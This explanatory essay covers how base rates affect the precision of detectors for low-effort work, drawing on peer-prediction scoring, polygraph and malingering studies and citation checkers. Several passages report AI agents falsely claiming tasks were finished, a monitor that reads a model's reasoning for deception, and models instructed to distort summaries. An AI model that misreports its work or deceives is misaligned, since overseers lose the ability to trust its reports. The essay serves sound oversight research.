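# Base rates and the reliability of low-effort detectors: from balanced experiments to deployed oversight

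## Low-effort detectors and the experiments that test them

A low-effort detector is a procedure for judging whether a person or AI system did a task properly or shirked it. Such detectors are useful to people who request work they can't easily check, such as an editor who receives reviews of a paper outside her field, a researcher who pays strangers online to write or label things, or an engineer who uses one AI system to assess another. Developers mostly test these detectors on samples that they deliberately fill with shirked work, often until it makes up about half the sample. In actual use, the share of shirked work may be two percent or ninety. The probability that a positive verdict is correct depends heavily on this share, which statisticians call the base rate or prevalence.

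Suppose a researcher hires three hundred online workers to read an article and write a paragraph about its argument. She has no answer key, because many different paragraphs could be right. Some workers read the article closely, while others skim the headline or paste the text into a chatbot and submit the output. She wants to keep only the paragraphs from workers who really read the article, and she has to decide whom to pay.

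*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that they attributed to a language model. They relied mostly on impressions, such as an AI-like writing style (63.6% of the 44), overly fluent or generic text (43.2%), and high similarity between different workers' answers (31.8%). Only five used an automated detection tool. Even so, 38.6% rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers, though nobody knows how many of the affected workers had actually shirked.

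### What counts as low effort

A response is low-effort when its author put in much less work than the task called for and much less than the author could have. Shirking means producing such a response. A genuine response is one made with real effort, though it can still be poor.

The condition about what the author could have given excludes inability. A student who struggles for a week with a proof and hands in nonsense has not shirked. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models effort in a way that helps show why detectors have trouble telling low effort from inability. An author in the model picks one of three levels of effort. High effort gives the author a full signal *x* about the item, say a paper under review. Low effort gives *f*(*x*), a fixed part of that signal. For example, the reviewer notices how well the paper reads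 but not whether its method is sound. No effort yields no signal. Because *f*(*x*) is a function of *x*, the careful reviewer has all the information the lazy one has, but the lazy one cannot recover *x* from *f*(*x*).

The model leaves out the author who makes a full effort but still produces *f*(*x*) because they lack training. This author's report looks exactly like the lazy reviewer's. A detector that uses only the text therefore measures missing information, and inferring low effort from that requires other evidence, such as the same author's work on similar tasks.

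Deliberate distortion is a separate problem from low effort. Someone who reads an article carefully and then misreports it has done the work, perhaps more than an honest summarizer, and the summary can be full of accurate detail. A detector designed to find missing information may therefore pass it, and a lazy summary that is vague but true may get past a detector designed to find falsehoods.

### Counting a detector's errors

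A detector gives each response a score for suspicion. Its user picks a threshold, and every response whose score crosses it gets a flag, the verdict "low-effort". Suppose an experimenter runs a detector on 200 responses, half of which she knows to be low-effort:

| | Low-effort | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

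The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of low-effort responses that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine responses that it flags, here 10%. The true negative rate, or specificity, is one minus the false positive rate. Each rate uses counts from only one column, so it doesn't depend on how many responses the other column holds. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 8, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a response is low-effort.

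Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are low-effort. The top row shows 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the other ten are false accusations. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 170 out of 200, or 85%. Both figures combine counts from both columns, so they depend on the class balance of the test set, which the experimenter fixed by choosing 100 of each. Prevalence, which nobody chooses, is the true share of low-effort output in the work the detector will eventually face.

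The AUC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random low-effort response gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Detecting low effort without an answer key

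The obvious approach is to ask a language model how good the response is. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tried this alongside their own method, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. When the judge did not have the news article being summarized, human-written reference summaries scored 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1, while summaries that GPT-4o-mini itself had written, under instructions to add hints of a conspiracy, scored 0.777. Giving the judge the article hardly helped (0.234 against 0.703). On reviews of scientific papers, when the judge did not have the paper, a deliberately lazy reviewer scored 0.777 and the real conference reviewers 0.383. A stronger judge might do better, but any judge that cannot check the content has little to grade except fluency, which is easy to produce.

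Peer-based detectors compare a response with other people's or models' responses to the same task, without judging its quality. If two reviewers have both read the paper, their reviews should overlap in ways that reviews of two different papers would not. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser used this idea in a payment scheme called peer prediction, which pays a person according to how well her report predicts someone else's. The scheme's designer had to know in advance how reports are statistically related, which is feasible when the reports are just "good" or "bad" but impractical when they are paragraphs of prose.

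Lu and colleagues saw that a language model already carries an estimate of how texts go together. Their generative peer prediction mechanism scores review A, the one under scrutiny, against review B, a peer's review of the same paper. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard form, so that shared phrasing and plain summary count for less. Review A then goes into the prompt of a second model, together with an instruction to write another reviewer's report. The mechanism does not let this model write freely. It feeds in the words of review B one after another and records the probability that the model assigned to each. The sum of the logarithms is the score:

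score(A) = log Pr(B | A)

The more review A helps to predict review B, the higher the score. The paper's example of a vague complaint, that the methods "do not seem very rigorous", fits thousands of submissions, so it predicts almost nothing about review B. If review A names a missing control experiment, review B is more likely to mention one too.

Some of the overlap, however, takes little effort to produce, because two people who have read only the abstract will both mention its topic. The same paper therefore proposes a variant that also puts the abstract into the prompt. The model then predicts review B from the abstract and review A, so a review that merely repeats the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. The source of the overlap also explains why, in the crowdsourcing survey, researchers took similarity between workers as a sign of shirking, while peer-based detectors take shared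 content as a sign of work. Workers may share phrasing because they used the same chatbot, or facts because they read the same article. A peer-based detector's reliability depends on how well it discounts overlap that comes from a common shortcut.

To test the mechanism, Lu and colleagues took human reviews from the 2020 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and replaced them with reviews by GPT-4, which stood in for lower effort. Across 500 trials, the mean score fell by 2.9 points, and the standard deviation of the change was 20.5 points. The fall is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0008) but nearly useless for judging a single review. The changes are roughly normally distributed, which implies that the GPT-4 review scored lower only about 56% of the time. When the prompt included the abstract, the mean fall was 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 14.7, which implies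 a lower score about 64% of the time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that in some of their tests the chance of a change in the wrong direction approaches one half. They consider this tolerable because an incentive scheme only needs honest work to score higher on average, but a detector that accuses individuals has to be much more reliable on each review.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the payment rule into a measuring instrument by subtracting how predictable review B was to begin with:

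score(A) = log Pr(B | A) − log Pr(B)

Averaged over many tasks, this estimates the mutual information between the two responses, which is how much one reveals about the other. The same paper reports perhaps the cleanest test of low effort in this literature. A language model reviewed 300 ICLR papers from their abstracts alone, as a reviewer who had not opened the paper would. Scores fell by 0.19 standard deviations, or by 0.57 when the method also conditioned on the abstract. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUCs of about 0.55 and 0.66. A GPT-4o judge that graded the reviews directly scored the abstract-only reviews 0.72 standard deviations higher. But on about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, the judge's scores correlated with the grades at 0.54, slightly above the 0.48 of the best information-based score.

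In the same paper, reviews by several of the larger language models scored above the human average. Human reviews scored higher only when the method also discounted strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed papers' authors had already stated. A machine-written text can therefore be informative, so machine authorship should not be equated with low effort. Whether the person who submitted the text shirked depends on what that person was obliged to do, which no measure of information can determine.

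Work on peer prediction has since moved from scoring models to training them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same difference of log probabilities with three roles: a source, whose answer is being evaluated; a target, whose answer is being predicted; and an expert, which makes the prediction. The score penalizes answers that omit information as well as answers that deceive. In the main training experiment, four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and a 135-million-parameter expert scored the answers. Training that contrasted high-scoring with low-scoring answers recovered most of the accuracy lost in an earlier round of training on deceptive answers. The paper's theorems cover a participant who deceives alone but leave collusion largely open.

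Robertson and Koyejo replace prediction with a simpler question. They give a language model, which they call the critic, two responses and a description of the task, and ask whether the responses come from the same source. The prompt tells the critic to look for shared specific details, similar topics, and overlaps that would be unlikely between responses to different sources. The critic gives one of three ratings, from clear evidence of a common source to none.

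The quantity behind this question is total variation mutual information, and the link between the two takes only a few steps. Let *P* be the distribution of pairs in which both responses concern the same source, and *Q* the distribution of pairs that join responses to unrelated sources. If responses carried no information about their sources, *P* and *Q* would be identical. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference, over all possible sets of pairs, between the probability that *P* gives to the set and the probability that *Q* gives to it. A yes-or-no critic picks out one such set: the pairs to which it answers "same source". The probability of this set under *P* is the critic's true positive rate, and its probability under *Q* is the critic's false positive rate. Therefore

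total variation mutual information ≥ true positive rate − false positive rate = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1,

with equality for the best possible critic. A real critic falls short of the best, so it errs toward finding too little shared information.

Suppose that, for one reviewer, the critic answers "same source" for 90% of pairs with peers' reviews of the same paper and for 10% of pairs with reviews of other papers. She scores 0.8. A reviewer who writes generalities that could apply to any paper might get 30% and 25%, for a score of 0.05. These rates describe how well the critic judges whether two reviews share a source. The detector's rates for catching shirkers have to be measured separately, in an experiment with known shirkers.

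Such scores are appealing in theory because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If an author rewrites, pads or scrambles a response without going back to the source, the information it shares with anyone else's response cannot increase. Low effort in Lu and colleagues' model is a case of this, since *f*(*x*) is a processed version of *x*. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover an author who goes back to the source and stuffs the response with names and numbers regardless of their use. This may raise the measured overlap while making the response worse. They also state that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. It therefore does not capture a fatal error that only one reviewer spots.

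### The experiments of Robertson and Koyejo

The experiments in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* cover ten domains: two collections of German sentences for translation into English, seven collections of texts for summarization (including dialogues, medical papers, news, US legislation and Reddit stories), and 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023 for peer review. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses except for some human-written texts, following 29 or 30 sets of instructions per domain. Each set defines an "agent", and the agents fall into four categories.

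Faithful agents do the task straightforwardly. Stylistic agents keep the content and change the manner, writing a translation as poetry or a summary in bureaucratic prose. Strategic agents distort: they alter numbers in a news story, or describe a paper as using a method that it does not use. Low-effort agents have orders to do little, for instance to summarize an article in three bullet points of at most five words each, or to take notes that would fit any machine-learning paper. The paper's lists of agents give these counts, to which the last two columns add the number of pairs that follow from them for each source text:

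| Task | Faithful | Stylistic | Strategic | Low-effort | Faithful–faithful pairs | Faithful–problematic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 54 |
| Summarization | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 60 |
| Peer review | 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 52 |

The paper groups strategic and low-effort agents together as "problematic," and its main results concern this pooled class. Only five agents in each domain are low-effort, and in summarization they make up a third of the problematic class. The low-effort group is itself varied, and in translation it includes one agent told to be heavily sarcastic, one told to exaggerate, and one told to use words a child could understand. A sarcastic translation may take more work than a plain one. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that some boundary cases are subjective. The boundaries hardly matter for their purpose, which was to detect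 any loss of information, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to cite the results as evidence about shirking.

The pooling also hides large differences between agents. In news summarization, the faithful agent's average score was 0.702 and the low-effort agent's was 0.386. The conspiracy-minded summarizer scored 0.623, close to the 0.636 for human reference summaries. So in this domain, the method detects low effort well but barely detects conspiracy-minded distortion.

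The pattern reverses in peer review. The faithful reviewer averaged 0.901, the low-effort reviewer 0.894, the real human reviewers 0.818, and the reviewer who misdescribed the method 0.758. On these averages, any cutoff high enough to flag the low-effort reviewer would also flag the human reviewers. The faithful and low-effort reviewers probably scored so close together because of the instructions. The low-effort reviewer had to limit its notes to two or three sentences per section, but a further step then expanded them into a full review on the same template that every other agent used. Two or three sentences per section are enough to show which paper the review is about, which is all the critic checks. The human reviewers probably scored low because nearly all their peers were copies of one model filling in one template.

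Averaging over a hundred papers still makes a detector look more reliable than it is when it has to judge one response at a time. Before running their study, Robertson and Koyejo chose to measure detection with Cohen's *d*, the difference between category averages in units of standard deviation, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. In the first version of their paper, it ranged from 1.82 for peer review to 7.24 for the Reddit stories. The revised version adds an AUC computed for each source text and averaged over the texts. Although the values of *d* seem to indicate near-perfect detection everywhere, this item-level AUC is only 0.544 for peer review, which means the method gets about 544 of a thousand comparisons right, where a coin would get 500. Xu and colleagues used a different method on reviews for the same conference, and their abstract-only test implies about the same result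 for their score without the abstract, so the weakness looks like a property of peer review and not of one critic.

The item-level AUC measures how often a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response, so it does not compare single responses either. This favors the detector because, by design, every problematic response is paired with a faithful one from a reliable peer. An overseer in the field does not know which peers are reliable, and she cannot tell from a pair's low score which of the two authors is at fault.

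Detection can be more reliable when each author is compared with many others over many tasks. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) did this with the same data, giving every agent a single average score and measuring how well the averages separated faithful from problematic agents. The AUC rose to 0.967 for summaries of medical papers, 0.938 for literary translation and 0.646 for peer review, even though the method used only a third of the possible scores. The medical figure means that the averages correctly ranked 58 of the 60 possible pairs of one faithful and one problematic agent. Those pairs come from only 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents, which is a small sample however many texts each agent summarized. The results still suggest that an overseer with two hundred pieces of work from each author can identify problematic authors far more reliably than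 one with a single piece from each, except perhaps in peer review, where the method was not much better than guessing even with a hundred papers per agent.

### Why experimenters balance their classes

The revised paper describes its classes as balanced. The numbers of agents are roughly balanced for summarization, with 14 good-faith agents (the faithful and the stylistic) and 15 problematic ones, and for peer review, with 16 and 13, but not for translation, with 21 and 9. The pairs used to compute the AUC are far from balanced. Peer review has 6 faithful pairs and 52 mixed ones. This imbalance doesn't distort the AUC, but it would distort other measures, such as accuracy, because a rule that called every one of those pairs problematic would be right 90% of the time.

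The main reason to balance an experiment is statistical power. Suppose an experimenter can label 1,000 responses, and her detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If she samples from a population in which 2% of responses are low-effort, she gets about 20 low-effort responses, and her estimate of the true positive rate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. With 500 responses of each kind, that margin shrinks to 3.5 points, while the margin for the false positive rate grows from 1.9 points to 2.6. Balance is also easy to achieve when she creates the low-effort responses herself by instructing a model to be lazy, because she knows every label for certain and doesn't need to find 500 natural cases, which would require a detector that already works.

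Balanced classes also make accuracy easy to interpret. A rule that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, so a higher score indicates skill. At 2% prevalence, a rule that never flags anybody scores 98%, and a useful detector can easily score lower. The AUC is easy to interpret even without balanced classes, because its chance level is 0.5 at any prevalence.

A balanced test can therefore estimate the true positive rate, the false positive rate, the likelihood ratio and the AUC, as long as its low-effort and genuine responses resemble those in actual use. It can't estimate prevalence, which the experimenter set, or precision in use, which by Bayes' rule depends on prevalence as well as on the true and false positive rates. A balanced test of ordinary size also measures very small false positive rates poorly. If it flags 5 of 500 genuine responses, the estimated rate is 1%, but the data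 are consistent with rates from 0.3% to 2.3%. When low-effort responses are rare, the ratio of false flags to correct ones is uncertain by nearly the same factor of seven.

The example in the table of counts shows how much the measures can diverge. When the same detector, at the same threshold, is run on 1,000 responses of which 50 are low-effort, it flags 40 of those and 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Precision drops from 89% to 30%. Accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%, although a rule that flags nothing would reach 95%. The AUC does not change, because it compares a randomly drawn low-effort response with a randomly drawn genuine one, regardless of how many of each there are. A reader can tell from a high AUC that the detector ranks responses well, but not what share of the responses it flags are low-effort.

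The AUC stays constant only while the score distributions for genuine and low-effort responses stay the same. With a detector that scores each text on its own, the mix of responses can change without affecting those distributions. A peer-based detector computes its scores from the other responses, so a different mix means different peers, and a genuine response has little in common with peers that are mostly empty. Lu and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that the peer worked hard and reported truthfully. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from a single language model, their method might give that model the highest score. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), which adapts peer prediction to crowd work where some workers rely on language models, assumes that the overseer already has samples of low-effort answers.

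## How precision and false accusations change with prevalence

An overseer can use the true and false positive rates from a balanced test, along with an estimate of prevalence, to calculate how many flags to expect and how many of them will be wrong. The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same at every prevalence. That assumption often fails, particularly for peer-based detectors, but precision can fall sharply even when it holds.

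### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are low-effort. The detector flags 70% of low-effort outputs and 10% of genuine ones. It therefore flags 70 of the 100 low-effort outputs and makes 990 false accusations among the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 70 of the 1,060 flags are correct, so precision is 6.6%. Precision is this low, even though the detector wrongly flags only one genuine output in ten, because there are 99 times as many genuine outputs as low-effort ones.

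The same steps give the figures for other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Low-effort outputs | Flags | Correct flags | False accusations | Misses | Precision | Low-effort share of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,006 | 7 | 999 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100 | 1,060 | 70 | 990 | 30 | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,600 | 700 | 900 | 300 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 87.5% | 25% |
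| 90% | 9,000 | 6,400 | 6,300 | 100 | 2,700 | 98.4% | 75% |

An experimenter with balanced classes sees only the 50% row and may report a precision of 87.5%. Someone who uses the detector where low effort is rare will get results closer to the top two rows. She won't learn how rare it is from the number of flags, which rises only from 1,006 to 1,060 when the number of low-effort outputs grows tenfold.

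The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the council expected of real polygraphs. With a threshold that catches 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so 99.5% of those who fail are innocent. With a much stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but the test catches just 2 spies, and 95% of those who fail are still innocent. If 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, take the same test, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. These figures come from a simple statistical model, not field results. Across the range of tests that the council examined, the base rate affected the ratio of false to correct accusations far more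 than the test's accuracy or the threshold did.

### Bayes' rule

To turn the counts into a formula, write π for prevalence and *N* for the number of outputs. There are π*N* low-effort outputs, and the detector flags π*N* × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. There are (1 − π)*N* genuine outputs, and it flags (1 − π)*N* × FPR of those, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels *N* and leaves Bayes' rule:

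precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The denominator is the flag rate, the share of all outputs that the detector flags. Precision equals π × TPR divided by the flag rate, and since the TPR is at most 1, precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate. If an overseer flags 10% of outputs when only 1% are low-effort, she knows without testing the detector that at least nine in ten of her flags are wrong.

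*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) illustrates this limit. It studies AI agents in simulated customer service that report a task as finished when the database shows otherwise. Such an agent may have tried and failed, so a false report is not always a sign of shirking. The main data set holds 8,146 runs in which the agent succeeded and 616 in which it falsely reported success, so about 7% of these runs were false successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, which matches Bayes' rule (0.07 × 0.72 / 0.10 ≈ 0.50). Even a perfect classifier could not have exceeded 70% precision at that flag rate, because only about 7% of the runs were false successes.

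Bayes' rule becomes simpler in terms of odds. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is π × TPR to (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the odds that a flagged output is low-effort. The right side multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone runs the detector, by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 70% divided by 10%, or 7. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to 7 to 99, so precision is 7 out of 106, or 6.6%.

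This form also gives the prevalence above which a flag is more likely to be right than wrong. Precision is one half when the odds after a flag are even, which requires prior odds of 1 to 7, or a prevalence of 12.5%. At that prevalence, 1,250 of every 10,000 outputs are low-effort, and the detector flags 875 of them along with 875 of the other 8,750. In general, the break-even prevalence is FPR / (TPR + FPR). Below it, an overseer who treats every flag as proof of shirking will be wrong more often than right.

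Where low effort is rare, catching more of it does little for precision. If the example detector caught every low-effort output at the same false positive rate, the likelihood ratio would rise from 7 to 10, and precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 6.6% to 9.2%. Halving the false positive rate instead would double the likelihood ratio and raise precision to 12.4%. Since the true positive rate can't exceed 100%, any large gain in precision has to come from lowering the false positive rate, which can keep falling toward zero. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but usually misses more low-effort outputs.

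### When most outputs are low-effort

At 90% prevalence, flags are almost always right, partly because low-effort outputs are so common. An overseer who rejected everything unread would be right 90% of the time. The errors that matter most are now among the unflagged outputs. The detector flags 6,400 outputs and leaves 3,600 unflagged, of which 2,700 are low-effort. If the company treats those 3,600 outputs as cleared and pays for them, three quarters of the outputs it pays for will be low-effort.

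The lack of a flag also changes the odds of low effort. The detector leaves 30% of low-effort outputs and 90% of genuine ones unflagged, so the odds are multiplied by 30/90, or one third. At 90% prevalence, they fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which means 75% of unflagged outputs are low-effort. The detector still helps, since 25% of unflagged outputs are genuine, compared with 10% of the whole batch. But someone who assumes that unflagged outputs are genuine because the detector rarely flags genuine work will be wrong about three quarters of them. At any prevalence above 75%, most of the outputs this detector leaves unflagged are low-effort.

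When low effort is rare, a detector looks better at clearing outputs than it is, just as it looks better at flagging them when low effort is common. At 0.1% prevalence, 99.97% of unflagged outputs are genuine, but 99.9% of all outputs would be genuine without any screening. In the National Research Council's example, 8 of the 10 spies pass the test at the stricter threshold, though they make up fewer than one in a thousand of those who pass. The council also worried that an agency that trusts the test may relax its other precautions, and each missed spy can do great harm.

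Psychologists who test memory can work in settings where faking is rare or where it is common. A patient suing over a head injury may hold back on a memory test to seem more impaired, so clinicians use tests that are easy enough for injured people to pass if they try. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, examined a test with 100 trials. In each trial, a person sees a simple drawing and then picks which of two complicated drawings contains it. The researchers asked 90 healthy volunteers, mostly students, to fake a brain injury. Another 33 healthy volunteers and 33 patients with real head injuries did their best. A cutoff of fewer than 95 correct answers flagged 55.6% of the fakers and about 5% of the honest participants.

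For this cutoff, Rüsseler and colleagues report a positive predictive power, another name for precision, of 0.94. That figure applies at the study's prevalence of 57.7% (90 instructed fakers among 156 participants). At a prevalence of 10%, the same two error rates give a precision of 0.55. Precision would be lower still in a clinic, where the honest people are all injured patients. The cutoff flagged 10% of the patients in the study and none of the healthy volunteers who did their best. With a false positive rate of 10%, precision at 10% prevalence is 0.38.

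The paper also tabulates predictive power at prevalences of 10%, 20% and 30%, mostly for looser cutoffs, and none of the values at 10% exceeds 0.29. Rüsseler and colleagues included several prevalences because they had no reliable figure for Germany and thought American estimates were inappropriate, since the two countries handle lawsuits differently. They mention estimates that 70% or more of patients in forensic assessments may be suspected of altering how they present themselves. If 70% were faking, 96% of the people flagged by the stricter cutoff would be faking, but so would 52% of those who passed. If 10% were faking, about 5% of those who passed would be. A clinician who doesn't know the prevalence can't tell whether to distrust a flag or a pass.

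### Three ways to count false accusations

The phrase "false accusation rate" can refer to several different figures, and people often quote one when the decision at hand depends on another. For the running example they are:

| | 1% prevalence | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the detector flags a given genuine output | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are false accusations | 93.4% | 56% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
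| False accusations per 10,000 outputs | 990 | 900 | 500 | 100 |

A genuine worker's risk of a false flag is the false positive rate, which is 10% for each output she submits, however many of her colleagues shirk. If she submits twenty outputs and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because a writing style that triggers one false flag is likely to trigger more. Fewer than 88% of genuine workers would then get a false flag, but those who did would tend to get several.

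A manager deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision and depends on prevalence. In the example, the detector flags 10% of genuine work, and at 1% prevalence a flagged worker is 6.6% likely to have shirked. A common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to infer from the 10% figure that the worker is 90% likely to have shirked. Balanced tests help this mistake persist because the share of genuine work that is flagged and the share of flags that are false are often close in those tests. At 50% prevalence, 12.5% of the detector's flags are false, so confusing the two shares gives an error of 2.5 percentage points. At 1% prevalence, the error is 83 points.

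The number of false accusations matters to whoever has to hear the appeals. It equals the false positive rate times the number of genuine outputs, so it grows with the volume of work. At 1% prevalence, a company that checks a million outputs instead of 10,000 makes 99,000 false accusations instead of 990, with the same precision. Prevalence has little effect on the number as long as most work is genuine. For 10,000 outputs, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% reduces false accusations only from 990 to 900. The false share of all flags drops from 93% to 56%, almost entirely because there are more correct flags.

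High precision can therefore hide a risk to genuine workers, which matters for fairness. When 90% of outputs are low-effort, the 1,000 genuine ones yield only 100 false accusations, and a manager who believes every flag is right 98.4% of the time. A genuine worker still faces a 10% risk of being flagged on each output, and her denial is harder to believe because justified flags outnumber false ones 63 to 1. At 1% prevalence, 990 of the 1,060 flags are false, so a manager who knows these figures should start out believing her.

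The National Research Council also uses the false positive index, the number of false accusations for each correct one. It is the reciprocal of the odds that a flag is correct. In the running example, it is 143 at 0.1% prevalence, 14 at 1% and one seventh at 50%. The index suits decisions about investigations because an agency can use it to estimate how many innocent people it will have to investigate for every guilty one it finds.

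### Carrying precision from one setting to another

Precision measured on one mix of cases is often quoted for another. The size of the resulting error is usually hard to measure, because someone who can't check the flagged cases can't count the false ones. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could count them. Their detector scanned prices of US stock index futures for jumps caused by economic announcements, and official calendars showed which of its detections matched real announcements. They had run the same detector on three sets of candidate times:

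| Candidate times | Number | Prevalence | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month, when most jobs reports appear | 200 | 82% | 111 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month, for inflation reports | 1,569 | 10.5% | 109 | 487 | 18.3% |

A researcher who validated the detector on the first two sets and averaged the results would expect a precision of 0.955 on the third. The measured precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 given by Bayes' rule.

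The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation uses the third set's own prevalence and true positive rate, which a researcher would not normally know in advance. Only the false positive rate of 36.1% came from elsewhere, from a mathematical model of random price movements. But the conclusion does not depend on using the third set's true positive rate. The detector caught 90% of the announcements in the first set and about 68% in the second, and with either of those rates, Bayes' rule predicts a precision between 0.18 and 0.23. The researcher would still need a decent estimate of prevalence. She would also need the false positive rate, which she could hardly have learned from the first two sets.

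The first set contains no false candidates, so any detector would have had 100% precision on it. The second contains only 36 false candidates, and a detector that accepted everything would have had 82% precision. A precision of 91% there is compatible with a very poor detector, and this one had a serious bug. It was meant to accept only price moves larger than ten standard deviations, but the code compared two-minute moves with the standard deviation of one-second moves without adjusting for the difference in length. Random movements grow with the square root of time, so the real threshold was 10/√120, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which ordinary price movements cross more than a third of the time. The bug was hard to notice where nearly every candidate was real. For the same reason, an overseer who tests a detector only on batches she already suspects will learn very little about how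 it treats genuine work.

Averages over several settings can also mislead. Across the three sets in Huang and colleagues, 41% of the detections were correct, which doesn't match the precision on any one set. The same problem can arise within a single service. Advani's counts imply that false successes made up about 11% of the apparent successes in airline tasks, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A detector with the running example's error rates would have a precision of 47% on the airline tasks, 49% on retail and 3% on telecoms. A company that knew only the overall precision would trust the telecoms flags far too much.

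Tests of citation checkers offer a closer parallel to low effort, because a fabricated reference usually means that nobody looked the work up. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared a range of language models and other tools on 1,119 references, 54% of which were fabricated or wrong in some detail. They then calculated precision at a prevalence of 2%, which they consider realistic for submissions to a conference. Four of the models show the range. The precision on the test mix follows from the published error rates:

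| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both precision columns, as the odds form implies. Prevalence multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, so the model with the highest likelihood ratio has the highest precision at any prevalence. But the best precision is one and a half times the worst on the test mix and six times the worst at 2% prevalence. When low effort is rare, precision is roughly prevalence times the likelihood ratio, so a detector with six times the likelihood ratio has nearly six times the precision. As low effort becomes more common,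 every detector's precision approaches 100%, so even large differences in likelihood ratio produce only small differences in precision.

A change in prevalence can even reverse how detectors rank on other summary scores. Developers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. On the test mix, Opus 4.7 has an F1 of 0.89 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.63, because Gemini misses more than half of the bad references. At 2% prevalence, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.19 for Opus and 0.24 for Gemini. A conference that picked its checker by F1 on a balanced test could therefore choose the one with the lower F1 in use. It might still prefer Opus, which catches nearly twice as many bad references, but it should know that about nine in ten of Opus's flags will be false. Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author and recommend that it lead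 only to a human check.

The 2% prevalence is uncertain. Published audits mostly count papers with at least one fabricated reference, and the share of such papers must be higher than the share of references that are fabricated. Opus 4.7's precision drops to 2.9% at 0.5% prevalence and rises to 71.6% at 30% prevalence.

Outsiders can sometimes put limits on what a precision figure means even when the developer doesn't report the share of positive cases in the test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, including false claims about what the model has done. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had an estimated precision of 81% and a true positive rate of 84%. The card doesn't give the share of conversations in that set that were deceptive. In conversations representative of real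 use, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning model.

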